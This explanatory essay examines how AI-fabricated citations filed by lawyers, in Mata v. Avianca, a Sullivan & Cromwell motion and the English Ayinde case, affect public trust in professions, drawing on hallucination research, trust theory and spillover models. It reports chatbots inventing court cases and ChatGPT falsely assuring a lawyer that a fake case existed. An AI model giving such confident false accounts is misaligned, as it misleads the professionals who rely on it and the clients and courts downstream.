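# How AI errors by professionals affect public trust in their professions

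## What trust in a profession is, and how an AI error can touch it

Lawyers, doctors, researchers and journalists use AI systems in their work, and those systems sometimes hallucinate, presenting false content as fact. When a professional passes such content on and the public finds out, people may lose some trust in the AI tool, the professional, the employer, or the profession as a whole. Few studies have measured how one member's AI error affects trust in an entire profession, so most of the evidence on that question is indirect, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one target of trust for a finding about another.

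An early and heavily publicised case, *Mata v. Avianca*, came from a federal court in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers responded with a filing that cited earlier court decisions. The judge, Castel, later found that six of those decisions did not exist. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had got the six from ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases.

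Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions it cited. The judge could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. In April, LoDuca submitted excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", named real appeal judges and used a docket number from a different case. It began as a claim over a man's death and turned into someone else's claim about an overbooked flight. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the court had never issued it. Mata's two lawyers did not admit until May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. On June 22, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

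All four targets of trust are present in this case, and Castel treated them very differently. He did not blame the tool, and wrote that there is nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI system for help. He assessed the two lawyers separately because the law did not let him assume that one knew what the other knew. The firm shared the penalty because Rule 11, the federal rule on court filings, normally holds a firm responsible for what its lawyers file. Lawyers as a body received no penalty, but he included this among the harms of fake opinions: "It promotes cynicism about the legal profession and the American judicial system." He offered no evidence for this prediction about the public's reaction, and he didn't need any to set a fine. The public may not divide the blame the way Rule 11 does.

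### How a language model comes to invent a reference

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns what text is like. It can learn spelling from patterns in the data because spelling follows rules, but no pattern will supply an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday.

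Their central result links the errors a model writes to the errors it makes in judging whether statements are true. If the probability the model gives to each statement is used to sort a set that is half true and half false, the model's own output will contain errors at a rate of at least twice the share of statements sorted wrongly, apart from small correction terms. This holds even if every sentence in the training text was true. A simpler version applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

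A legal citation contains both sorts of fact. A model can easily learn the pattern of "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", but which case appears in that volume at that page is about as arbitrary as a birthday. A model can therefore format a citation correctly even when it gets the case wrong.

The second stage is supposed to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage them. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is therefore worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Tuning models to score well on such tests trains them to guess. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong.

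How well known a work is makes a large difference to how accurately a model cites it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) checked 100 references from the model GPT-4.1 and found that accuracy rose with the number of times other papers had cited a work. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. A lawyer with a narrow question about bankruptcy and an aviation treaty needs much more obscure sources. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes part of the mechanism in one of its Claude models. A circuit makes the model decline questions by default, and a second signal, triggered by familiar names, switches that circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model has nothing else stored about it, the refusal can switch off anyway, and the model then invents a plausible answer.

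Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer is a poor check. Schwartz did ask whether "Varghese" was real, and ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and was available in the standard legal databases. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from that period often supported a wrong answer with further false claims, although they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked about them separately. This tendency may partly explain the answer Schwartz received.

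Newer models still fabricate citations, at least when they work from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from medical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Across all models, 55.4% of the responses cited works that do not exist. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The model with the lowest rate, 10.2%, scored that low partly because it declined about half the requests. When a reference pointed to a real paper, the list of authors was right only about half the time. The wrong lists usually had the correct first author but made-up co-authors. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models with a different method and found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%.

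These rates apply to one way of using the tool. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose from a supplied list of real papers, and at most 1.2% of their citations matched nothing on the list. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that systems which tie citations to an authoritative database consistently produce fewer fabrications. A professional who knows this can avoid most of the danger, which affects how much blame they deserve when a fabricated citation gets through.

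### Why the client cannot catch it

Mata had no realistic way to check his lawyers' filing. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) calls relying on an expert whose work one cannot check "epistemic dependence". A layperson usually has no evidence for what an expert asserts, cannot do the inquiry that would produce the evidence, cannot judge its quality, and may not even understand it. But the layperson can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig thinks this reliance is rational, because someone who refused to defer to any expert would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

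A layperson can still check on an expert, but mostly by asking other experts. In the New York case, opposing lawyers, a judge and a court clerk uncovered the truth, and the client did none of the checking. This suggests why trust in the profession matters separately from trust in any one lawyer. A client who doubts their lawyer can ask another, but that helps little if they have come to doubt lawyers in general.

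Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another is sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. The Mata filing failed this condition. Mata relied on LoDuca, LoDuca relied on Schwartz, his colleague of more than twenty-five years, and Schwartz relied on ChatGPT, which had no evidence.

A fabricated citation is an unusual expert error, though, because people outside the profession can recognize it. Judging whether a precedent supports an argument takes a lawyer, but almost anyone can look up whether the precedent exists, and Schwartz himself testified that he knew of free websites for doing so. Until someone looks, a fake easily gets past even specialists. *HALLMARK* (2026) cites an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at a leading AI conference, all of which had passed expert review. Once a fake is found, people who could never judge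 a lawyer's reasoning may treat it as a sample of all the work they can't see.

### What trust is, and what an error does to it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Mata's position fits this definition because his claim depended on a document whose preparation he could not supervise.

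They name three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a lawyer may deserve trust in state court but not in federal court. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. The three can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

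People who read a news story about an invented case could doubt the lawyer's ability, because he did not understand the tool, or his integrity, because he signed something without reading it. The Mata record supports both complaints. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, had never used ChatGPT before, and testified that he never thought a case could be made up. Judge Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. He found bad faith because Schwartz had looked for "Varghese", failed to find it and kept quiet, and because LoDuca had sworn to papers without asking a single question about them. LoDuca had also lied about a holiday to get more time. Castel added that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth in March or April.

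Benevolence matters less here. Nobody showed that the lawyers wished Mata harm, and the judge found neither personal animus nor a financial motive. Still, a client in Mata's position may lose arguments that real precedents could have supported.

Integrity probably matters most to a member of the public who only reads about such a case. Mayer and colleagues propose that it matters most early in a relationship, before one party has had a chance to learn about the other's goodwill, and a newspaper reader never gets past that stage. However, this stretches their model, which they built for two specific parties. They warn that researchers who don't make clear who trusts whom tend to shift from one target of trust to another. Lawyers as a group don't share one level of skill or one set of principles, and someone who reports distrusting them might mean the typical lawyer, the bodies that discipline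 lawyers, or the next lawyer they will have to hire.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone, and depends partly on how trusting that person is in general, while trustworthiness is a quality of whoever is relied on. Schwartz's research was as unreliable on March 1 as it was on the day of the fine, and all that had changed was that people knew about it. So a fall in trust after an AI error is not automatically a harm. The useful standard is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the person or profession is. Clients who had assumed that every citation in every brief was sound may be better off a little warier, but those who decide after one story that all lawyers invent cases have probably become too distrustful.

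Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that an institution has the right to its authority, so a losing party can think a judge incompetent and still obey the ruling. Castel had damage to legitimacy in mind when he worried that a future litigant might defy a ruling by pretending to doubt that it was genuine.

### What makes an occupation a profession

A profession, in the usual sense, is an occupation whose members need credentials to enter it, owe duties to the people they serve, answer to standards that the occupation helps set and enforce, and put their names to their work. Law has all of these features. Schwartz could not file in the federal court because he was not admitted there. New York's conduct rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court or leave one uncorrected, and a judge can refer offenders to disciplinary authorities. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs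 a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Journalism and research fit the definition less well. Journalists have bylines and codes of ethics but need no licence in most countries, and researchers have degrees and peer review but often no client.

The signature matters most for AI errors. By signing, a named person assures the reader that they have checked the work and will answer for it, whatever tools went into it. Credentials and professional discipline give a reader who has never met that person reason to believe the assurance. If a few professionals turn out to have signed work they hadn't checked, the reader has some reason to doubt other signatures. How much reason depends on whether the profession catches and punishes the offenders.

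### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with a rating scale, on which people say how far they trust a named target, for instance from 1 to 7. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story, say one with an AI error and one without, and compare their ratings. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference to the error, but the participants are reacting to a story and have nothing at stake. Pollsters ask large samples similar questions, often about whole professions, and can track the answers over years, but they can't easily tell which event caused a change.

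Other studies look at behaviour, such as whether people follow advice or go back to the same provider. Behaviour has consequences, but it is an imperfect sign of trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when they lack alternatives. For example, a defendant who thinks poorly of lawyers will usually still hire one.

To compare results from different scales, researchers often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the answers. Suppose one group reads about a lawyer's error and rates the lawyer 4.5 on average, while another reads the same story without the error and gives an average of 5.0. If the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Researchers can't use a large d for trust in the lawyer in the story to judge trust in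 lawyers generally unless they asked about that too.

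## Theories of when one member's failure is held against the group

When a lawyer makes an error, people may lose trust in that lawyer alone or in other lawyers too. Spillover is a change in trust in a group's other members caused by one member's failure. Psychologists, marketing researchers and economists have tried to explain when it happens. Their theories are mostly about politicians, brands and officials rather than professionals who use AI, and they differ on who loses trust.

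### One scandal, two opposite effects

*Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (Bless and Schwarz, 1991) found that thinking about a scandal lowered trust in politicians as a group but seemed to raise trust in particular politicians who had no part in it. The participants were 32 students at the University of Mannheim who had no party preference. Half wrote down the names of politicians involved in the Barschel scandal, a West German affair that resembled Watergate, before giving any ratings, and the other half did so afterward. All rated the trustworthiness of West German politicians in general and of three well-known politicians outside the scandal on a scale from 1 to 11. Some rated politicians in general first, and others started with the three individuals.

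Among students who rated politicians in general first, those reminded of the scandal gave an average rating of 3.4, compared with 5.0 for those who were not. Among students who rated the three individuals first, the averages were 5.6 with the reminder and 4.9 without it. The fall was statistically significant at the 5% level and the rise narrowly missed it, but the two effects clearly differed (p < 0.008).

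Their explanation, the inclusion/exclusion model, is also the subject of *Constructing reality and its alternatives* (Schwarz and Bless, 1992). To judge something, people form a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. They include the scandal politicians in their picture of "politicians", which makes that picture worse. When they judge one other man, the scandal politicians can't be part of the picture, so they become part of the standard, and he looks better by comparison.

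Students who thought about the scandal and rated the three individuals first then rated politicians in general at 5.5, compared with 4.1 without the reminder. The same scandal lowered or raised trust in the whole group depending on which question came first. Question order could similarly affect a poll that asks about "your own doctor" before "doctors".

The experiment had only eight students per condition, but Bless, Igou and colleagues found both effects again in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*. The effects shrank when people also had other politicians in mind. A bigger limitation of the original experiment is that the students already knew about the scandal. It changed only whether they were thinking about it, so it can't show how long a loss of trust lasts.

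Bless and Schwarz expected unknown politicians to lose trust, because people have to judge a stranger by the group. They didn't test this. If they are right, a client who reads about *Mata* might think better of their longtime lawyer and worse of lawyers they don't know. Real scandals can also reduce trust in other members of a group without making any of them look better by comparison. Von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020), in *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, questioned the same voters before and after a scandal broke during an election campaign. Among supporters of the candidate involved, those who knew a lot about the scandal came to trust other politicians less.

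### Treating the offender as an exception

People can protect their view of a group by deciding that the offender is not typical of it, which psychologists call subtyping. Weber and Crocker (1983) compared subtyping with "bookkeeping", in which every case shifts the view a little, and "conversion", in which one dramatic case overturns it. Participants read descriptions of lawyers containing a fixed amount of information that contradicted the stereotype, either concentrated in a few individuals or spread over many. The stereotype survived better when the contradictions were concentrated in a few lawyers, as subtyping predicts. When they were spread over many, the results fitted bookkeeping.

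Another experiment by Weber and Crocker suggested that people discounted the extreme cases as unrepresentative. Johnston and Hewstone (1992), in *Cognitive models of stereotype change*, also found that only the perceived typicality of the members who didn't fit the stereotype explained whether it changed.

Subtyping, or treating atypical members as exceptions, may have only a modest effect. In *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, Spicer and Sanborn (2017) showed 116 students descriptions of 90 lawyers. Most of the traits described, such as "incompetent" and "lazy", went against the stereotype of an intelligent, industrious lawyer. These traits were either concentrated in 60 lawyers who had no others or spread as evenly as possible. The students estimated how many lawyers in 100 would have each trait. Their estimates for the unflattering traits rose as they read more, though less when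 the traits were concentrated. But a pure bookkeeping model, which adjusts the stereotype with each description and includes no subtyping, fitted their answers almost as well as the best model did.

If subtyping matters for AI errors, one lawyer who files ten fake citations should hurt trust in the profession less than ten lawyers who file one each. *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation* (Kunda and Oleson, 1995) found that people also use whatever else they know about a deviant to justify treating that person as an exception. Schwartz's inexperience with federal courts and ChatGPT gave them ample grounds to do so, but inexperience with AI becomes a weaker excuse as its use becomes ordinary. Subtyping also protects only a good reputation, since someone who already thinks lawyers are careless has no reason to see a careless lawyer as an exception.

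### What people think caused the error

In psychologist Bernard Weiner's version of attribution theory, which deals with how people explain behaviour, it matters whether a cause is internal to the person, stable, and within the person's control. Schwartz's failure to check "Varghese" on a free website was internal and controllable, so people would probably blame him for it. His inexperience with chatbots was internal but temporary. The tendency of language models to invent citations was external to him and has persisted through several generations of models, which makes it a reason to distrust the tool.

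Whether one member's failure is held against the profession depends on whether other members share the cause. Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* gives the example of a soft drinks company in trouble over sugar. If people connect high sugar levels with soft drinks in general, they will judge other companies guilty by association. In the same way, an error caused by a common habit of signing unread filings under time pressure would count against a great many lawyers, while one caused by a single lawyer's laziness would count only against that lawyer.

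People may not accept an external cause when an offender blames the chatbot. In four experiments, Uzunogullari (2024), in *Brands in Crises*, found that consumers thought less of a brand that denied responsibility, even when its supplier had done wrong. Uzunogullari attributes this to people expecting powerful companies to look after anyone who is harmed. That reasoning fits a large law firm or a newspaper better than a lawyer working alone.

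### Whether the offender is typical

In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006), Roehm and Tybout used three experiments to identify when a scandal at one brand damages beliefs about its competitors and its whole product category. Their reasoning, as Arway (2019) explains in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, is that the scandal must bring the category or competitor to mind, and people must think it is informative about them. A scandal at a typical member of the category easily meets both conditions. Contaminated beef at McDonald's makes people think of fast food, and other burger chains sell beef too. By the same logic, a fabricated citation from an ordinary lawyer doing ordinary work should damage the profession more than one from an eccentric lawyer.

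Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment with fictional outbreaks at real restaurant chains. An outbreak at a leading chain put people off its direct competitor but hardly affected lesser-known chains. An outbreak at a lesser-known chain put them off both kinds of competitor, and even some restaurants outside its style of fast food. If the leading chains are the typical ones, this contradicts the idea that a typical member's failure does the group more harm. Perhaps people know enough about McDonald's to blame it alone, but see a chain they barely know as just another burger place. If so, an error by an obscure lawyer, whom readers know only as a lawyer, might harm the profession more than an error by a famous one.

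After car recalls, negative talk is most likely to spread between cars when a dominant brand is involved or the brands come from the same country, according to the American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017). Customers of a single product can also react in opposite ways. *Persistent consumer response to a nationwide food safety recall in urban India* reports that after a scandal over Maggi noodles, households that had bought Maggi regularly bought more of other noodle brands, while infrequent buyers bought less of them. People who need a lawyer are in much the same position as the regular buyers, who needed a replacement.

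### When suspicion keeps itself going

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Tirole treats spillover as a sensible response to missing information rather than a habit of mind. A group's reputation comes from its members' past behaviour, which outsiders see only in part. Clients would have no use for the reputation of lawyers in general if they could see everything a lawyer had done, but no lawyer would have a selfish reason to protect that reputation if clients could see nothing.

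In the working-paper version of Tirole's model (1993), each client chooses between giving an agent a valuable job that cheating could ruin and a safer, less valuable one. Some agents are always honest and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who weigh the gain from cheating against the better jobs they may lose later. Clients sometimes find out that an agent has cheated before, but some past cheating goes undetected.

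Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of agents are honest, 10% are dishonest and 40% are opportunists, and that an agent who habitually cheats still has a clean record half the time. If the opportunists behave, then out of every 100 agents, 90 behave well and 5 cheat but have clean records, so an agent with a clean record is trustworthy with probability 90/95, or about 95%. If the opportunists cheat, 50 honest agents and 25 cheats have clean records, and the probability drops to 67%. A client who wants to be 80% sure will trust a clean record only in the group where opportunists behave. Both situations can last. If a clean record earns better work, opportunists have a reason to keep theirs clean, provided that clients catch cheats often enough. If it earns nothing, they have no reason to avoid cheating.

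Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes very profitable for one period, and everyone who can be tempted cheats. Because they now have cheating on their records, they continue. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but clients can't tell them from cheats who haven't been caught. If the suspicion lasts long enough, honesty isn't worthwhile for the newcomers either, and they cheat too. Under these conditions the group never recovers by itself, and a crackdown that lasts only one period doesn't help. The published version also shows when a group can rebuild its reputation.

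For a lawyer, "cheating" could mean signing a filing without checking its citations. A chatbot that drafts the filing in seconds makes this more tempting, and unlike Tirole's shock, the temptation lasts more than one period. If the gain is large enough compared with the risk of exposure, the situation in which lawyers behave well may no longer be stable. But a fake citation is easier to expose than most bad legal work, which makes this kind of cheating riskier.

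Tirole's model has a second version for cases where customers never learn who did the work. Car buyers don't know which worker fitted the brakes, so they judge the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has to dismiss careless workers. Newspapers are closer to this case, because many readers know the paper better than its reporters. The employer's reputation then depends on whether it deals with employees who make errors.

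### How much one case should change a reader's mind

Clients in Tirole's model know how many agents of each kind there are, whereas newspaper readers have to estimate the share of careless lawyers from the cases they happen to see. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given evidence, provides a benchmark for how much that estimate should change.

Suppose the reader's belief about the share is a Beta(2, 38) distribution. This is roughly the belief of someone who has checked 40 lawyers and found 2 careless ones, and its mean is 2/40, or 5%. For a Beta(a, b) belief, finding k careless lawyers among n chosen at random changes the mean to

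(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Seeing one careless lawyer raises the estimated share of lawyers who are careless to 3/41, or 7.3%. Seeing ten in a row raises it to 12/50, or 24%. Spicer and Sanborn used the same kind of rule in their models of how people revise stereotypes.

But this reader has made a mistake if the ten lawyers came from the news. Reporters look for lawyers who cited fake cases and ignore the rest. In a country with a million lawyers, a newspaper could find ten careless ones whether the true share was 1% or 20%, so ten stories barely help to tell which is right. The reader needs to know how many lawyers were checked. If the ten turned up in a random check of 1,000, the estimate should become 12/1,040, or about 1.2%, which would be good news about lawyers. A count of fabricated citations in court has the same weakness unless it comes with the number of filings examined.

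The size of the change also depends on perceived homogeneity, which is how alike people think the members of a group are. With a Beta(0.1, 1.9) belief, the reader's average estimate is again 5% (0.1/2). But the reader thinks the share of faulty members is probably close to zero and could be large, because whatever makes one member fail would make many fail. A single failure, treated as a random draw, raises the estimate to 1.1/3, or 37%.

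An AI tool may lose more trust than a profession after the same error, partly because everyone who uses a given chatbot gets answers from the same model, so a fault that one user sees probably affects the others. Lawyers train and work separately, so one lawyer's error is weaker evidence about the rest. A reader could start with the same 5% estimate for both, follow Bayes' rule exactly, and still lose far more trust in the chatbot. This argument assumes that people see AI systems as more alike than professionals, which experimenters have tested. People can also generalize too much from one AI system to others. Fabrication rates differed widely among the models Naser tested, so one model's failure is a poor guide to all of them. Selective news coverage also misleads people about chatbots, because reporters don't write stories about correct citations.

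By the same arithmetic, the 7.3% and 37% estimates that follow one failure both return to 5% after 19 good results in a row. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can see that many in a morning, while someone who only reads about chatbots in the news may never see any. Regular users should therefore be quicker to forgive an isolated error.

### What each theory predicts

The theories can all be partly right. They differ most over professionals who had nothing to do with the error. Bless and Schwarz expect people to trust the well-known ones more by comparison, while Tirole expects people to trust newcomers less because of what earlier members did. A study that asks only about trust in "lawyers" as a group would miss both effects.

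| Theory | The AI tool | The individual professional | The profession | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion/exclusion: Bless and Schwarz | AI tools in general lose trust; a familiar rival tool may gain | Well-known colleagues of the offender may gain; strangers lose | Loses trust while people have the case in mind | Well-known colleagues lose as much as the profession does |
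| Subtyping: Weber and Crocker | Other tools lose little if the faulty one seems unusual | The offender takes most of the loss | Loses little from a few odd cases, more from many ordinary ones | One repeat offender does as much damage as many people with one error each |
| Attribution theory | Loses if people see invention as its lasting fault | The offender loses most if checking was easy | Loses if people think other members share the cause | Trust in all three stays the same when the stated cause changes |
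| Typicality: Roehm and Tybout | A typical chatbot's failure hurts other AI tools | Competitors who resemble the offender lose | Loses most when the offender is typical | Untypical offenders do as much damage or more |
| Collective reputation: Tirole | No direct prediction | Newcomers lose along with the offenders | Can stay distrusted for a long time | Trust returns soon after a brief crackdown |
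| Bayesian updating with perceived homogeneity | Loses a lot after one failure | The offender's colleagues lose only a little | Loses a little after one failure | People who think a group's members are alike react no more strongly to one failure |

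## The court record of fabricated citations

People's ability to dismiss careless lawyers as exceptions depends partly on who those lawyers are. Court decisions are a good source of this information because judges usually name the lawyer, describe the mistake and explain any penalty. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such decisions in a public database.

### What the database counts

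Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve fabricated citations. Others involve false quotations from real cases, or real cases that don't support the argument. In many entries, the court only gave a warning.

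*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The most recent breakdown comes from the legal data company Vaquill (2026), which downloaded the database on October 12, when it held 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 (68%) were American. That share is weak evidence that American lawyers are especially careless, because Charlotin can search American court records more easily than most others.

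Most of the people in the database are not professionals. In the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the British barrister Lee (2026) attributes 64% of his entries to self-represented people and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. His list is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that the percentages are not error rates. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, also finds that self-represented people make up most of the worldwide total. Treating the headline figure of 2,334 cases as a count of lawyers' errors therefore blames the profession largely for the errors of people who had no lawyer.

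The number of American decisions involving a lawyer has still grown quickly. Vaquill counted 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Yet the worldwide count for all parties fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, and he thinks the total is modest, "all things considered".

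Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The database grew by 150 between October 10 and late November, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older decisions. The errors are also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to catch than an invented case because someone has to open the decision and read it, and spotting a misstatement of law may take legal training. A falling count could therefore mean that lawyers have become more careful or that their errors have become harder to detect.

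### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn examined the American entries involving lawyers or paralegals from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up where the lawyers worked. Her 114 cases involved 129 firms and other employers. Solo practices made up 50.4% of these employers, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

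At first sight this favours subtyping, since a reader could decide that the offenders are overworked lawyers at the edge of the profession who use a cheap chatbot because they can't afford research staff. Some repeat offenders also make subtyping easy. For example, courts called out one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days.

But Pfefferkorn herself describes the American legal profession as dominated by solo and small-firm lawyers, so they aren't really marginal. Her figures also count firms rather than lawyers or filings, and one large firm can employ as many lawyers as hundreds of small ones. Without knowing how many filings come from each kind of firm, we can't tell from the 90% share whether small firms make more of these errors than their share of the work would predict. People who need a divorce or have an injury claim also see a small-office lawyer as a typical lawyer. If Roehm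 and Tybout are right that a typical member's failure does a group more harm, errors by these lawyers hurt the profession more than errors by less typical ones would.

The errors are also widely spread. Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and together they account for about a tenth of the sample. In the larger October 2026 data, the American entries involving lawyers came most often from ordinary contract, injury, civil rights and employment disputes. Weber and Crocker's results suggest that subtyping works poorly when errors are this scattered, so someone who read the whole database would struggle to treat its lawyers as a few odd cases.

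Hardly anyone reads the whole database, of course. Most people see a handful of news stories, and reporters prefer the stranger ones.

### An elite firm apologises

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms on Wall Street, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of the Prince group, whose parent company, Prince Global Holdings, was being liquidated abroad. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed problems with the motion's citations. On April 18, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn and admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

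The firm had mandatory training on AI and told lawyers in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed these rules and that the firm's ordinary citation check had also missed the errors. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that he took personal responsibility, apologised for the whole team, and telephoned the opposing lawyers to thank them. The letter listed about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, though some fixed human mistakes.

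*Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026), from the legal news site Above the Law, concluded, "This is a profession problem." Sullivan & Cromwell advises OpenAI on the safe and ethical deployment of AI. If lawyers at a firm with so much money, training and staff still file fake citations, a lack of money or experience can't be the whole cause. The cause begins to look like something lawyers share, which under attribution theory would lead people to blame the whole profession.

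The letter also let readers limit the blame to particular people, because it described sound rules that those people had broken. Other large firms had been in this position before Sullivan & Cromwell. Pfefferkorn's sample included K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with over 1,000 lawyers. The errors have also occurred outside private practice. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent in a High Court dispute.

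Above the Law is a publication for lawyers, so its reaction is a poor guide to what the public thought. If law firms are like the restaurant chains in the Washington State University experiment, corporate clients may have grown warier of other elite firms while people with a local lawyer carried on as before. Nobody seems to have measured either group's trust in lawyers.

### Whom judges blame

Judges rarely blame the tool, and they often don't know which one the lawyer used. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 321 that list the tool as "Implied" and 145 that list it as "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common named tool, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers. In *Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using one of these, CoCounsel from the legal publisher Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, responded that even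 tools from trusted legal technology companies can make errors. Judges thus treat an unreliable tool as a reason for the lawyer to check. Clients may see it differently. Pfefferkorn holds the companies partly responsible and thinks they should not oversell their products or hide their shortcomings.

Courts mostly blame the lawyer who signs a filing, whoever wrote it. When an outside contractor's draft contained fabricated citations, Alberta's Court of Appeal held in *Reddy v. Saroya* that the lawyer on the case "bears ultimate responsibility". The lawyer's response to the error also strongly affects the penalty. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware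 magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but sanctioned only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. Because penalties reflect the lawyer's honesty afterwards as well as the seriousness of the error, they are a poor measure of how much trust the error destroys.

Supervisors and firms get less consistent treatment. The leading English judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), examines the conduct of several people involved in one case. Frederick Ayinde sued a London council for failing to house him while it reviewed his case. A pupil barrister (a barrister still in training) wrote Ayinde's legal grounds and cited five cases that don't exist. She worked on instructions from Haringey Law Centre, a small charity, where a paralegal handled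 the file under a solicitor's supervision.

When the council's solicitor asked about the missing cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed them as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor told the paralegal to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we", which made the law centre adopt the barrister's error as its own. The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required both to be referred to their regulators.

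Two senior judges then examined each person's conduct. They cleared the paralegal completely, since she had referred every question to her supervisor or the barrister and followed their instructions. The barrister denied using AI to prepare the citations, although she later said that she might have drawn on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The judges thought that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but they decided not to start proceedings, partly because a short hearing could not easily settle the facts.

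The judges also wrote that heads of chambers and managing partners must now take practical steps to make sure that everyone who provides legal services understands their duties when using AI. They said that in future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have done so. This comes closer than *Mata* did to holding the profession itself responsible.

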